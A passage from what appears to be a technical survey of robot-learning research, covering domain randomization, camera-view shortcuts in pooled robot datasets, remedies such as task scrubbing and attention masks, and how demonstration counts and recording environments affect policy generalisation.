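Variety still mattered when the images were realistic. Huang and colleagues took half the simulated movements and made either one video of each or two with different decoration. Average success on the opening tasks was 0% with one video per movement and 65% with two. Generated video therefore combines realism with a form of domain randomization.

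It also depends on real data, because the video model learned from about 130,000 clips of real robots. A team that counts only the demonstrations used to train the policy would leave out these clips.

### Which variations help a robot policy

Jin and colleagues measured the effects of realism and randomness separately in more than 10,000 real trials. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on 100 simulated demonstrations per task. More realistic rendering improved real-world success, but most of the gain came between low and medium quality. More realistic physics also improved success, but by less than rendering did.

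They also varied five features of the simulation, alone and in combination. The table averages the real-world results over five tasks, such as pressing a bell and stacking bowls.

| Features varied in training | Average success on the real robot |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Backgrounds | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and backgrounds | 34.2% |
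| All five | 37.8% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that varying geometry matters more than varying appearance. In the real tests, they changed the tablecloth, lights, objects, distractors and positions, but did not plan to change table height or camera position. The benefit of varying these two in simulation may therefore come from small mismatches between the simulated and real set-ups, like the benefit of camera variation in 2017.

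Training with distractors helped far less here than in the 2017 experiment. Only some of the real trials tested for clutter, so averaging over all trials dilutes the benefit. Also, if a policy usually fails on an empty table, adding distractors can't lower its success rate much.

How often the simulator changes the scene also matters. Drawing a new background for every frame, instead of one for each demonstration, raised average success by 5.6 points. Doing the same for camera position raised it by 5.9 points, but doing so for lighting raised it by only 0.8. With just 100 demonstrations per task, a background that stays fixed throughout a demonstration could help the network identify that demonstration and reproduce its movements. *DexMani* (2026), which trains a robot hand to rotate objects, uses both schedules. It changes the object's colour, the light direction and the camera at each simulation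 reset, and the brightness and contrast in every frame. The policy then runs on real camera images without further training.

Which features are most useful to vary in training depends on the test. *VLK* (2026) trained a walking humanoid robot in reconstructed scenes and tested it in simulation under changing lights and camera positions. The robot succeeded 41% of the time when training varied neither, 48% when it varied only the camera, 87% when it varied only the lighting, and 90% when it varied both. Lighting mattered much more than the camera, the reverse of the result for robot arms. Both studies fit the view that varying a feature in training helps to the extent that the feature changes in the test.

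The same holds when engineers alter recordings of a real robot instead of simulated scenes. *ReShoot* (2026) recoloured the objects in recorded demonstrations. When tested on objects in new colours, a policy trained only on the original recordings failed in all 40 trials, while one also trained on the recoloured recordings succeeded in 47.5%. On a separate task in the original conditions, adding the recoloured data seemed to lower success from 70% to 50%, but 20 trials are too few to be sure.

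Researchers have begun to test simulation-trained robots from more than one viewpoint, which the 2017 experiment did not do. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026), a real robot arm had to open a microwave guided by two of three randomly placed cameras. Each policy had 30 trials, ten with each pair of cameras. One design was better than the two alternatives at both grasping and opening, although all the policies had learned from the same randomised images. A policy's ability to handle a new viewpoint therefore depends on the network's design as well as the variety of its training images.

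## Robot policies that follow the camera view instead of the instruction

A simulator can give every demonstration a new camera position, but laboratories that record real robots usually keep their cameras fixed. Developers therefore pool recordings from many laboratories to add variety. One such pool, Open X-Embodiment, holds over a million episodes, and many general-purpose robot policies have trained on it. Xing and colleagues found that these policies may choose a task based on how the scene looks and ignore the instruction.

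In SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces scenes from two of the pool's datasets, three of these policies received the instruction to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead. The pool contains the spoon task in its Bridge dataset, but the coke can task occurs only in another dataset, RT-1.

### How clean datasets make a biased pool

Suppose one laboratory records a robot moving spoons in a toy kitchen, and another records a robot moving cans on an office counter. Within each dataset, every recording has the same view, so the view gives no clue to the task. Pooling the two datasets creates a spurious correlation, because the kitchen view now predicts a spoon task and the office view predicts a can task.

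Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 tasks in Open X-Embodiment, of which only 165 appear in more than one dataset. They seem to count tasks by instruction wording, so the true overlap may be somewhat larger. Most of the datasets have fewer than ten tasks.

To compare the images, they ran the first frame of each episode through two pretrained encoders and scored each dataset by

diversity = 1 / (average of exp(−t · d²)),

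where d is the distance between the encodings of two episodes, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With t = 20, every robot dataset scored far below ordinary image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a newer dataset whose makers aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The exponential inflates such differences. If all pairs of images were equally far apart, halving d² from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the score about 150-fold, so the ranking is more informative than the ratios.

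Instructions differ less between laboratories than images do, because most laboratories ask their robots to pick things up, put them down, or open and close them. Xing and colleagues suspect that this makes policies rely on the visual cue. In a simple linear model, they show that moving two groups of examples further apart along a feature increases the first gradient on that feature in about the same proportion. The large differences between laboratories' images would then shape the policy sooner than the small differences between their instructions. They also cite earlier evidence that networks learn simpler patterns first, but the preference for features that vary more is their own hypothesis.

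Some datasets in the pool have the same problem on a smaller scale. In one from Carnegie Mellon, the scene and the task change together. In one from Berkeley, people moved in the background, and their movements happened to coincide with changes of task. But in Language Table, the lighting changes occasionally and independently of the task, so it does not create a shortcut.

### How much the camera view reveals about the task

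Xing and colleagues use mutual information to measure the link between view and task. Here the target object stands for the task. Suppose a pool has two equally large parts that share no camera views or objects, and that view and object are independent within each part. The object is u and the view is v, with values u₁ and v₁ in one part and u₂ and v₂ in the other.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when there is only one possibility, 1 for two equally likely ones and 2 for four. Mutual information, I(u, v), is the number of bits by which knowing the view reduces uncertainty about the object. The result follows in four steps:

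1. The view reveals which part a recording comes from. With two equal parts, that is worth 1 bit.
2. Within a part, the view reveals nothing more about the object, so I(u, v) = 1.
3. Identifying an object takes 1 bit for the part, plus the average uncertainty within the parts. So H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and H(v) has the same form.
4. Normalised mutual information divides I by the average of the two entropies. With C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), it equals 2I / (H(u) + H(v)) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

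With one view and one object in each part, C is 0 and the result is 1, the highest possible value. With four equally likely views and four equally likely objects in each part, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the result is 4/12, or about 0.33.

Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within each part weakens the spurious correlation. But the information is still 1 bit, and only the entropies it is divided by have grown. A policy that recognises the kitchen can still rule out every object from the office, however many objects the kitchen has.

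Training on several tasks per camera view also helps, because the image alone is then less likely to reveal the task. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) shows that ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable training loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has seen the image. If each view has only one task, that uncertainty is zero, and the policy can ignore the instruction without raising its loss. If each view has four equally likely tasks and nothing else in the image reveals which one applies, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and the policy can lower its loss by using the instruction.

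Overlap between the parts reduces the mutual information between view and object. Suppose each of two parts has its own view and its own object, and someone then films a third object from both views, so that the four combinations of view and object are equally common. Half the recordings now show the third object, which could appear in either view, while in the other half the object still determines the view. The mutual information therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.5.

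| Pool | Information the view gives about the object | Uncertainty left after seeing the view | Normalised information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One view and one object per part | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Four views and four objects per part | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.33 |
| One view per part, with a third object in both | 0.5 bit | 1 bit | 0.40 |

The normalised figure is slightly lower for the varied pool than for the pool with the shared object, even though only the shared object weakens the link. It is therefore worth calculating the unnormalised information too.

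Overlap also has to be balanced. Suppose both parts contain the same two views and the same two objects. In one part, 90% of recordings use the left camera and 90% show a cup. In the other, 90% use the right camera and 90% show a bowl. View and object are independent within each part, but when the parts are pooled, 82% of recordings pair the left camera with the cup or the right camera with the bowl. The view therefore still provides 0.32 bit of information about the object. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on the normalised information for overlapping parts, but that limit would be zero in this case, so it needs an extra condition, such as that shared views and objects are equally common in both parts.

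### Simulated tests with swapped cameras

Xing and colleagues tested their predictions in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, on tasks in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names that place. The researchers built two sets of demonstrations, each with its own starting places and range of camera angles. They trained a policy on both sets, then tested it with the angles swapped.

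Only one bowl was left in the scene, so the image alone showed where to reach. A policy that went to a starting place from the other set was therefore ignoring both the bowl and any instruction.

The team tested three models. They trained two from scratch: Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction, and MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model. They fine-tuned the third, Pi0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. All three could fail completely when the camera angles within each set were too similar or the two sets were too far apart. Widening the range of angles within each set, or moving the two ranges closer together, raised success above zero. More starting places per set reduced the shortcut in MiniVLA and Pi0 but not in Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it received no instruction it could use instead.

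With slightly more varied training data, a policy stopped following the shortcut to the wrong place, but it needed more variety still before it began to complete the right task. A policy with a success rate of zero may therefore already rely less on the shortcut. The team chose camera angles near the point where behaviour changes and used different settings for each model, so the results show the direction of each effect but not its typical size.

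More camera views can also make the problem worse. In one test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of views from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own view, and MiniVLA's success on swapped views fell to zero. If ten equally common tasks share two views, five to each, the view provides 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task. With ten views, it provides all 3.3 bits.

Ordinary tests tend not to reveal when a policy ignores its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the image alone usually indicated the task.

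### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues repeated the test on a real arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned Pi0 on 40 demonstrations. In the 20 from the left camera, the arm put a bag of tissues on a plate, and in the 20 from the right camera, it put a bag of snacks there. Both bags were on the table every time, so the policy had to choose between them. The team then tested the policy by pairing each instruction with the other camera's view.

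People watched a video of every trial and scored the robot's behaviour. A clear attempt at the wrong task scored 1, unclear behaviour scored 0.5, and an attempt to follow the instruction scored 0, even if it failed. The shortcut score is the average of these scores.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects, each from one view | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added, filmed from both views | 0 | 0.75 |
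| Generated views added | 0.15 | 0.55 |

In the new demonstrations, the arm put paper in a basket. The training data still didn't show the tissues from the right or the snacks from the left, but the policy now followed the instruction from either side. A laboratory may therefore not need to film every object from every camera, which would quickly become expensive as objects and cameras were added.

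The experiment lacks a control in which the third object is filmed from only one camera. Adding that object also gave the policy more demonstrations and another instruction, and either might have helped on its own. The control would have separated these effects from the effect of the bridge. With ten trials per condition, the gap between 0.75 and 0.55 could also be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the improvement over 0.2.

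In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) used a similar idea to help one robot learn from another. They recorded different robots doing the same task with the same objects and layout, then matched the recordings step by step. Adding these pairs raised success on real robots by an average of 22.5% over training on large unpaired datasets. Matched recordings helped most when the robots had different grippers or arms. For changes in camera view and appearance, broadly varied data helped more than data matched to the new robot's conditions.

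### Generated views and swapped objects

When new recordings are too expensive, developers can alter existing ones. The generated views in the table came from ZeroNVS, a diffusion model that takes one image and renders the same scene from another angle. Xing and colleagues used it to convert every left-camera image into a right-camera image and vice versa, so that each task appeared in both views.

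Others had already used ZeroNVS to prepare robots for camera positions not known in advance. *RoVi-Aug* (2024) moves the virtual camera by a random amount within fixed limits. *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (2024) draws the shifts from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 cm in its real-robot tests. *InfiNoVA* (2026) reconstructs each demonstration in 3D and then renders new views from the reconstruction, which keeps the geometry consistent.

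Generated views may introduce their own shortcut, like the pasted edges in the kitchen scenes. In the converted data, the tissue task seen from the right is always a generated image, while the snack task seen from the right can be a real one. A policy that can distinguish generated images from real ones could still connect a real image from the right with the snacks, and all the test images are real. This might explain why a shortcut score of 0.15 remained with generated views while none remained with the third object, but the experiment does not test this.

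Xing and colleagues also broke the link between camera view and target object by swapping the objects in the images. For this test they made the correlation stronger. The left camera recorded only bananas on a yellow tablecloth, and the right camera recorded only watermelons on a bare table. A program cut the target out of each image, filled the hole, pasted the other object in its place, and put the original object back elsewhere as a distractor. The shortcut score on the real arm fell from 0.8 to 0.25. In SIMPLER, where they fine-tuned Pi0 on 242 successful episodes from the Bridge and RT-1 scenes, it fell from 1.0 to 0.68.

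These scores do not measure how often the robot completed the task. Xing and colleagues left out success rates because their cutting and filling was too crude, and a recorded grasp that suits a banana may not suit the watermelon pasted over it. The original demonstrations showed only one fruit at a time, while the tests showed both, so some of the improvement may come from practice at choosing between two objects.

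Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which cues policies rely on when trained on the full pool, or tested their remedies at that scale. *OXE-AugE* (2025) shows that images can be altered at scale. It replaces the robot in 16 of the pool's datasets with other robots, producing 4.4 million episodes, and reports gains of up to 45% on unfamiliar combinations of robot and gripper. But it leaves the camera view, background and objects unchanged, so it does not address most of the links between task and scene.

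### Policies that follow the instruction to the wrong place

A robot that reaches for the wrong thing may still have used its instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models on LIBERO tasks by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location from the scene's original task. Pi0, Pi0-FAST and, in most attempts, Pi0.5 used the instruction only to recall where the requested object had been in its own training scenes, and went there even though something else was there now.

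Zhang and colleagues then moved the requested object and examined two routes by which the instruction can influence the arm in Pi0.5. The instruction can affect the movement directly, or it can work through the image by marking where the named object is. With neither route blocked, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. That number fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route instead. Pi0.5 could evidently find the object, but the direct route usually sent the arm to the old location. With objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made little difference, and the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts.

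They used this result to correct Pi0.5 without retraining it. At each step, their method strengthens the effect of the image route and subtracts the effect of the direct route. The success rate on one set of tasks with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

This shortcut links an object's name to its location, so the demonstrations would have to show the object in more places to break it. Filming the same scenes from more cameras would leave the link intact.

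### Scrubbing task cues out of the image

Training data only partly explain the camera shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the LIBERO camera test with more models and found large differences between policies trained on the same demonstrations. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, although it is much smaller than Pi0. Replacing its vision-language component with PaliGemma, which Pi0 uses, made it highly prone to the shortcut. A component from Qwen2.5-VL also did badly, despite better general benchmark scores. SmolVLA did follow the scene in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so a policy that resists one cue may still rely on another.

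Gerigk and colleagues also blocked parts of the models layer by layer. Visual information pushed the policy towards the wrong task in the early layers, and in SmolVLA the instruction corrected this in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, the instruction's effect was weak or in the wrong direction.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, makes the visual cue harder to use during training. They attach a small classifier to the visual features and train it to guess the task. The classifier's training signal passes back into the visual part of the policy with its sign reversed, which trains that part to make the classifier fail. The camera-trap researchers who tried to hide the time of day or the location used a similar reversal.

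A new classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so scrubbing doesn't erase the cue. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the policy learns to rely on the instruction because the visual features keep shifting during training while the instruction stays the same.

The table gives averages over three training runs with the two camera views far apart. "Wrong task" is the share of swapped-view attempts in which the robot attempted the task associated with the camera view instead of the instructed one. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older vision-language component.

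| Policy | Training | Success, swapped views | Wrong task, swapped views | Success, familiar views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 10% | 0% | 62% |
| SmolVLA | Scrubbed | 73% | 0% | 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Ordinary | 4% | 45% | 37% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Scrubbed | 64% | 0% | 66% |
| MiniVLA | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| MiniVLA | Scrubbed | 26% | 0% | 44% |
| Pi0 | Ordinary | 0% | 99% | 70% |
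| Pi0 | Scrubbed | 48% | 0% | 69% |
| Pi0.5 | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| Pi0.5 | Scrubbed | 28% | 28% | 45% |

Pi0 gives the clearest evidence that scrubbing removes a shortcut, because its success on familiar views hardly changed. SmolVLA improved greatly although it had no shortcut to remove. Its visual part is normally frozen, and the extra trainable layers that scrubbing requires there may account for some of the gain. Pi0.5 was the least reliable, and in one of its three runs it still chose the wrong task about 90% of the time.

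Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, both the cup's colour and a blue towel in the background matched the correct side. When these cues pointed to the wrong side, scrubbing raised SmolVLA-V1's success rate from 0% to 100% and SmolVLA's from 47.5% to 92.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The strength of the reversed signal needs careful tuning. Gerigk and colleagues chose it for each model partly by its success in the swapped tests, so the results are somewhat optimistic. They do not yet have a reliable way to choose it from familiar scenes alone. Every experiment also used only two tasks. When a policy has hundreds of tasks, recognising them from the image is legitimately useful, since a drawer suggests opening and a cloth suggests folding, and scrubbing might make this harder.

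### Guiding attention with masks

A policy can also learn which parts of the image matter. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to produce a mask from the image and the instruction. The mask is close to 1 on the robot and the objects it needs, and close to 0 elsewhere. They named the method after the fovea, the small area of the retina that sees fine detail.

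The policy still receives the whole image. During fine-tuning, an extra term in the loss penalises differences between the mask and the policy's attention, which is the weight it gives to each patch of the image:

L = L_action + λ · ‖attention − mask‖²,

where both maps are scaled to add up to 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When this penalty pulls against learning the movements, the method removes the conflicting part of its gradient. In one run, this happened in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. The finished policy runs without the mask network, so the method doesn't slow the robot down.

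Sun and colleagues tested four policies on eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and making coffee. The harder scenes contained three to five irrelevant objects with random materials. The table shows their results averaged over the eight tasks. Motus predicts actions using a pretrained model of how scenes change.

| Policy | Familiar scenes, ordinary | Familiar scenes, with masks | Added distractors, ordinary | Added distractors, with masks |
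| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 78% | 82% | 34% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% | 65% | 27% | 50% |
| Pi0.5 | 83% | 88% | 41% | 71% |
| Motus | 86% | 89% | 53% | 79% |

Pi0.5 controlled a real arm in five tasks, including assembling furniture and folding cloth, with 30 trials per task and condition. Average success rose from 27% to 53% with unfamiliar distractors, such as spare furniture parts. In familiar scenes, it rose from 60% to 69%, whereas scrubbing lowered it.

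These gains cannot be compared with those from scrubbing. Sun and colleagues added distractors that had no link to any task in training, so the ordinary policies may have failed because the clutter was new to them rather than because they had learned a shortcut. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, adding random distractors to the training scenes, as Tobin and colleagues did in 2017.

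The remedies also suit different cues. A mask can steer a policy away from a towel or a spare part beside the target. It is less likely to remove a camera shortcut, because changing the camera also changes how the target and the robot look, just as cropping leaves coloured light on an object. Scrubbing can work against any visual cue that predicts the task, including the camera view, but it needs at least two labelled tasks and is not obviously useful for a robot that does one job among unfamiliar clutter. The mask network needs people to mark the relevant objects in a few frames of its training videos, and software extends the marks to the rest.

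Attention maps are weak evidence that either problem has gone. Sun and colleagues report that the overlap between Pi0.5's attention and masks drawn by people rose from 0.17 to 0.93 in familiar scenes, but their loss trains the policy to produce such maps. Gerigk and colleagues directly penalised Pi0's attention to the image. The instruction then had far more influence by their internal measure, but Pi0 still chose the wrong task in 68% of attempts with swapped views. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Pi0.5's attention for the object's name followed the object to its new location, but the arm usually went to the old one.

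## Robots taught in many rooms

Masks and scrubbing are meant to compensate for demonstrations that show too few kinds of scene. A developer can also record demonstrations in more places. Each new room takes people's time, so it helps to know how many rooms are enough and whether new lamps, tables or camera positions matter most.

### Which changes upset a robot most

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, changed one feature of the scene at a time. Their robot, an arm on a wheeled base, had to pick up the object named in the instruction, such as a Pepsi can. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations of 13 skills, recorded at three locations with three tables. For the tests, the team covered the tabletop or the wall behind the workspace with patterned paper, shone coloured lamps on the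 scene, swapped the distractor objects, or turned the robot's head, which holds the camera.

| Change from the training scene | Versions tested | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 91.7% |
| New background | 3 | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 2 | 83.3% |
| New distractors | 3 | 80.6% |
| New table surface | 3 | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 2 | 45.8% |

Each version had 12 trials, so the order of the three mildest changes could easily be due to chance. The drop to about 50% for the table and camera changes is too large to be due to chance.

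The team used the same patterned paper on the wall and on the table, so the pattern cannot explain why it did so much more harm on the table. Two likely reasons are that the table surrounds the target object and that the training recordings contained many backgrounds but only three tables. The recordings also contained only one camera angle, so the ranking reflects what varied in the training data as well as how hard each change is.

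The simulated results support this reading. Xie and colleagues built a simulator, Factor World, in which policies learned to move a block to a goal, move a block between bins and open a door. New table textures and camera positions were again harder for the policies than new lighting and distractors. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and moving the table was about as hard as changing its texture. New backgrounds were the easiest change for the real robot, but they were harder than lighting or distractors in simulation, where the training data had no extra variety of backgrounds.

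Training in more environments helped with every factor. When the team spread the same number of demonstrations over 100 simulated environments instead of 5, the largest gap in success rate between familiar and changed scenes shrank from 40 percentage points to less than 10.

The ranking also depends on the size of each change. When the team widened the range of camera and table positions from 2.5 cm to 7.5 cm either way, the gap for those factors roughly doubled. A 5 cm camera shift and a red lamp can't be measured in a common unit, so a harsh enough lamp might well widen the gap more than a slight turn of the camera.

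### Two changes at once

A new room changes the table, the lighting and the background together, so Xie and colleagues also tested pairs of changes. The real robot succeeded 52.8% of the time with only a new table surface, 55.6% with a new table surface and background, and 50.0% with a new table surface and distractors. They conclude that the effects of most pairs of changes do not compound, so developers can work on each factor separately.

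The real trials are too few to establish this. New distractors alone reduced success to 88% of its normal level. If they had the same effect on a new table surface, success would be 0.88 × 52.8%, or about 46%, which is too close to 50% to tell apart with 36 trials. The simulation gives better evidence. In 16 of 21 pairs, success with both changes was within 6% of success with the harder change alone.

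The two misleading cues in UrbanCars did compound, perhaps because both pointed to the same wrong answer. An unfamiliar tablecloth and lamp don't point the robot towards any particular wrong movement.

Demonstrations of other tasks can also add useful variety. Of the real demonstrations, 35.2% came from the setting used in the tests, and the rest showed tasks such as opening a fridge. A policy trained on all of them performed better in changed scenes than one trained only on that 35.2%. The team then cut the full set to the size of the smaller one, which left far fewer demonstrations of picking things up. A policy trained on this reduced set still did about as well under most changes. Distractors were the main exception, with 44.4% success compared with 75.0%.

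### Counting rooms, objects and demonstrations

Xie and colleagues studied the factors separately but had only three real locations. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead let everything in a room vary naturally and counted the rooms. Their demonstrators used a hand-held gripper with a camera, so they could record in new places without bringing a robot.

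The team started with two tasks. In one, the robot tips a bottle over a mug and then stands it on a coaster (the cap stayed on). In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad. For each task, they made three collections:

- 32 objects in one environment
- one object in 32 environments
- 32 environments, each with its own object.

Each object or environment had 120 demonstrations, about 90% of them usable. From each collection, the team trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects or environments, using all the demonstrations for each, half of them, a quarter, and so on down to 1/32. They skipped combinations with too few demonstrations in total, which left 21 policies per collection.

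The researchers tested every policy in eight new environments, with eight new objects, or with both. Testers ran the policies in shuffled order without knowing which was which, and gave each step of the task 0 to 3 points. A policy's score is the share of the maximum points it earned.

The team varied the number of rooms and the number of demonstrations separately, so readers can compare policies that learned from the same number of demonstrations spread over different numbers of rooms. The table does this for the third collection, with about 450 demonstrations in every row.

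| Environments, each with its own object | Demonstrations in each | Bottle score | Mouse score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The mouse score more than doubled without extra demonstrations, whereas going from 2 to 10 locations had made no difference to the camera-trap classifier. The policies generalised better to new objects than to new rooms. They scored 0.81 and 0.80 on new objects after training with eight objects in one room, but 0.69 and 0.60 in new rooms after training with one object in eight rooms.

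### The power law and its limits

Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score follows roughly a power law,

1 − S = β · N^(−α),

where S is the score and N is the number of objects, of environments, or of environments that each have their own object. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Fitting the line to the published mouse scores for the third collection gives

1 − S ≈ 1.26 · N^(−0.683).

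For 16 environments, the formula gives a shortfall of 1.26 × 0.15 = 0.19 and so a score of 0.81, compared with a measured score of 0.79. Each doubling of the number of environments multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−0.683), or 0.62. A score of 0.99 means a shortfall of 0.01, which requires about 1,190 environments. Lin and colleagues predict 1,191 from their own fit.

That prediction extrapolates to 37 times the largest number of environments they tested, and it depends on six points that do not lie on a straight line. Going from one environment to two reduced the shortfall by only 2%, while going from 16 to 32 reduced it by 62%. Under a pure power law, enough environments would also remove every failure. If some failures have other causes, such as a gripper that slips, the score would level off below 1. Lin and colleagues considered adding a constant to allow for this, but six points were too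 few to justify it.

More demonstrations in the same rooms soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment, or about 400, 800 and 1,600 in total. In a separate test with 16 environments and four objects in each, scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although the team had more than 6,400.

They therefore recommend using as many places as possible, with 50 demonstrations and one new object in each. Using several objects per room helped when there were few rooms, but made almost no difference with 16. Each of these policies had only one task, but giving each room its own object would be riskier for a policy with several tasks, because the view could then reveal the task.

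The team tested the plan on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the demonstrations for both in one afternoon. The table shows success over 40 trials per task in eight new environments with new objects.

| Task | Average success | Worst environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle and mug | 85.0% | 40% |
| Mouse on pad | 92.5% | 80% |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% | 60% |
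| Unplugging a charger | 90.0% | 60% |

Each environment had only five trials, so the lowest success rates are rough estimates. Still, success of about 90% in unfamiliar rooms after so little recording is good evidence that collecting varied data is worth the effort for a single simple task.

The policy needed a pretrained encoder as well as the recordings. On the bottle task, it scored 0.90 when the team started from a large pretrained DINOv2 encoder and fine-tuned all of it. It scored 0.03 with an encoder of the same design trained from scratch on the same recordings, and 0 with the pretrained encoder frozen.

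### The Pi0.5 test with up to 104 locations

*π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced the Pi0.5 policy, tested whether training in more homes also helps a robot that follows many different instructions. Its developers had about 400 hours of demonstrations from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. They trained versions of the policy on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version trained on the same number of distinct samples, so the versions with more locations did not have more data.

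The robots then had to put dishes in a sink, put things in a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes that were not in the training data. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as a control trained on recordings from the test homes, which suggests that little of the generalisation gap was left.

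In a second test, the robot had to pick up whichever item an instruction named. Training in more locations helped here too, and performance improved faster for familiar kinds of object than for new ones.

These policies had trained on more varied data than the number of locations suggests. Before this stage, every version had trained on recordings from other robots, including arms fixed to surfaces in a wide range of homes, so even the version with three locations may have learned from many more than three homes. Without this earlier training, the policy trained at 104 locations did much worse, and so did the control, even though its training data included the test homes.

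Further tests removed one source of data at a time. Leaving out data from either the fixed arms in homes or the various laboratory robots significantly lowered performance on the household tasks. Leaving out captioned pictures and other web data made no clear difference to those tasks, but it made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar kinds of objects.

These results suggest that about 100 homes can be enough when a policy also has plenty of other data, but they do not show that 100 homes would be enough without it. The comparison with the control measures only the difficulty that unfamiliar homes add. Pi0.5 still made mistakes that can occur in any home, such as repeatedly opening and closing a drawer while putting things away.

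### Changing one thing at a time

Few laboratories can record in 100 homes. If pairs of changes seldom compound each other's effects, as Xie and colleagues found in simulation, laboratories shouldn't need to record every combination of conditions. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how many combinations they can leave out.

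In one experiment, a robot had to put a fork in a container in an office kitchen. The researchers varied five factors, each with four possible values: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and the texture of its surface. Covering every combination would take 4⁵ = 1,024 settings. Starting from one base setting and changing one factor at a time takes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16. With ten demonstrations per setting, that is 160 demonstrations instead of 10,240.

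The table shows the settings that each of four plans would use for two factors with three values each. Each pair lists the first factor's value, then the second's.

| Plan | Settings recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | All nine combinations |
| L | (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (1,2), (1,3) |
| Stair | (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3) |
| Diagonal | (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) |

The L plan returns to the base setting before it varies another factor, while the Stair plan keeps each change and adds the next one to it. With five factors of four values each, both plans need 16 settings, but the L plan leaves each factor at its base value in 13 of them, and the Stair plan spreads the values more evenly. The Diagonal plan needs the fewest settings, but it pairs each value of one factor with only one value of every other factor, so a policy cannot learn that the factors vary separately.

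In simulations with two factors of ten values each, the three shorter plans often came close to the Complete plan with only 20 scene changes instead of 100. With five factors, only the Stair plan did much better than choosing settings at random.

For the real robot, Gao and colleagues first used the L plan and tested unseen pairs of values, such as a new fork on a new table surface. Each of the ten pairs of factors had nine such combinations, for a total of 90 tests.

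| Training data | Successes in 90 tests |
| --- | --- |
| L plan and earlier robot recordings | 59 |
| L plan only | 28 |
| One setting and earlier robot recordings | 22 |

The earlier recordings came from BridgeData V2, a large public collection. The recordings and the L plan worked well only together. Success also depended on which factors the team combined. The robot succeeded in 8 of 9 tests with a new fork and a new table surface, but in only 2 of 9 with a new fork position and a new table height. Position and height both change how the arm has to move, so the robot needed a grasp it had never seen. For such factors, a collector may have to record more of the combinations.

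The team then tested the robot in two other kitchens. When training also included the earlier recordings, the policy trained on the Stair plan succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, compared with 24 for the L plan and 1 for a single setting. Varying the scene during recording clearly helped, but the Stair plan's advantage over the L plan is less certain, because a difference of seven in 40 attempts could arise by chance. Without the earlier recordings, the L plan did better, with 11 successes to the Stair plan's 0.

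### Stress tests on LIBERO

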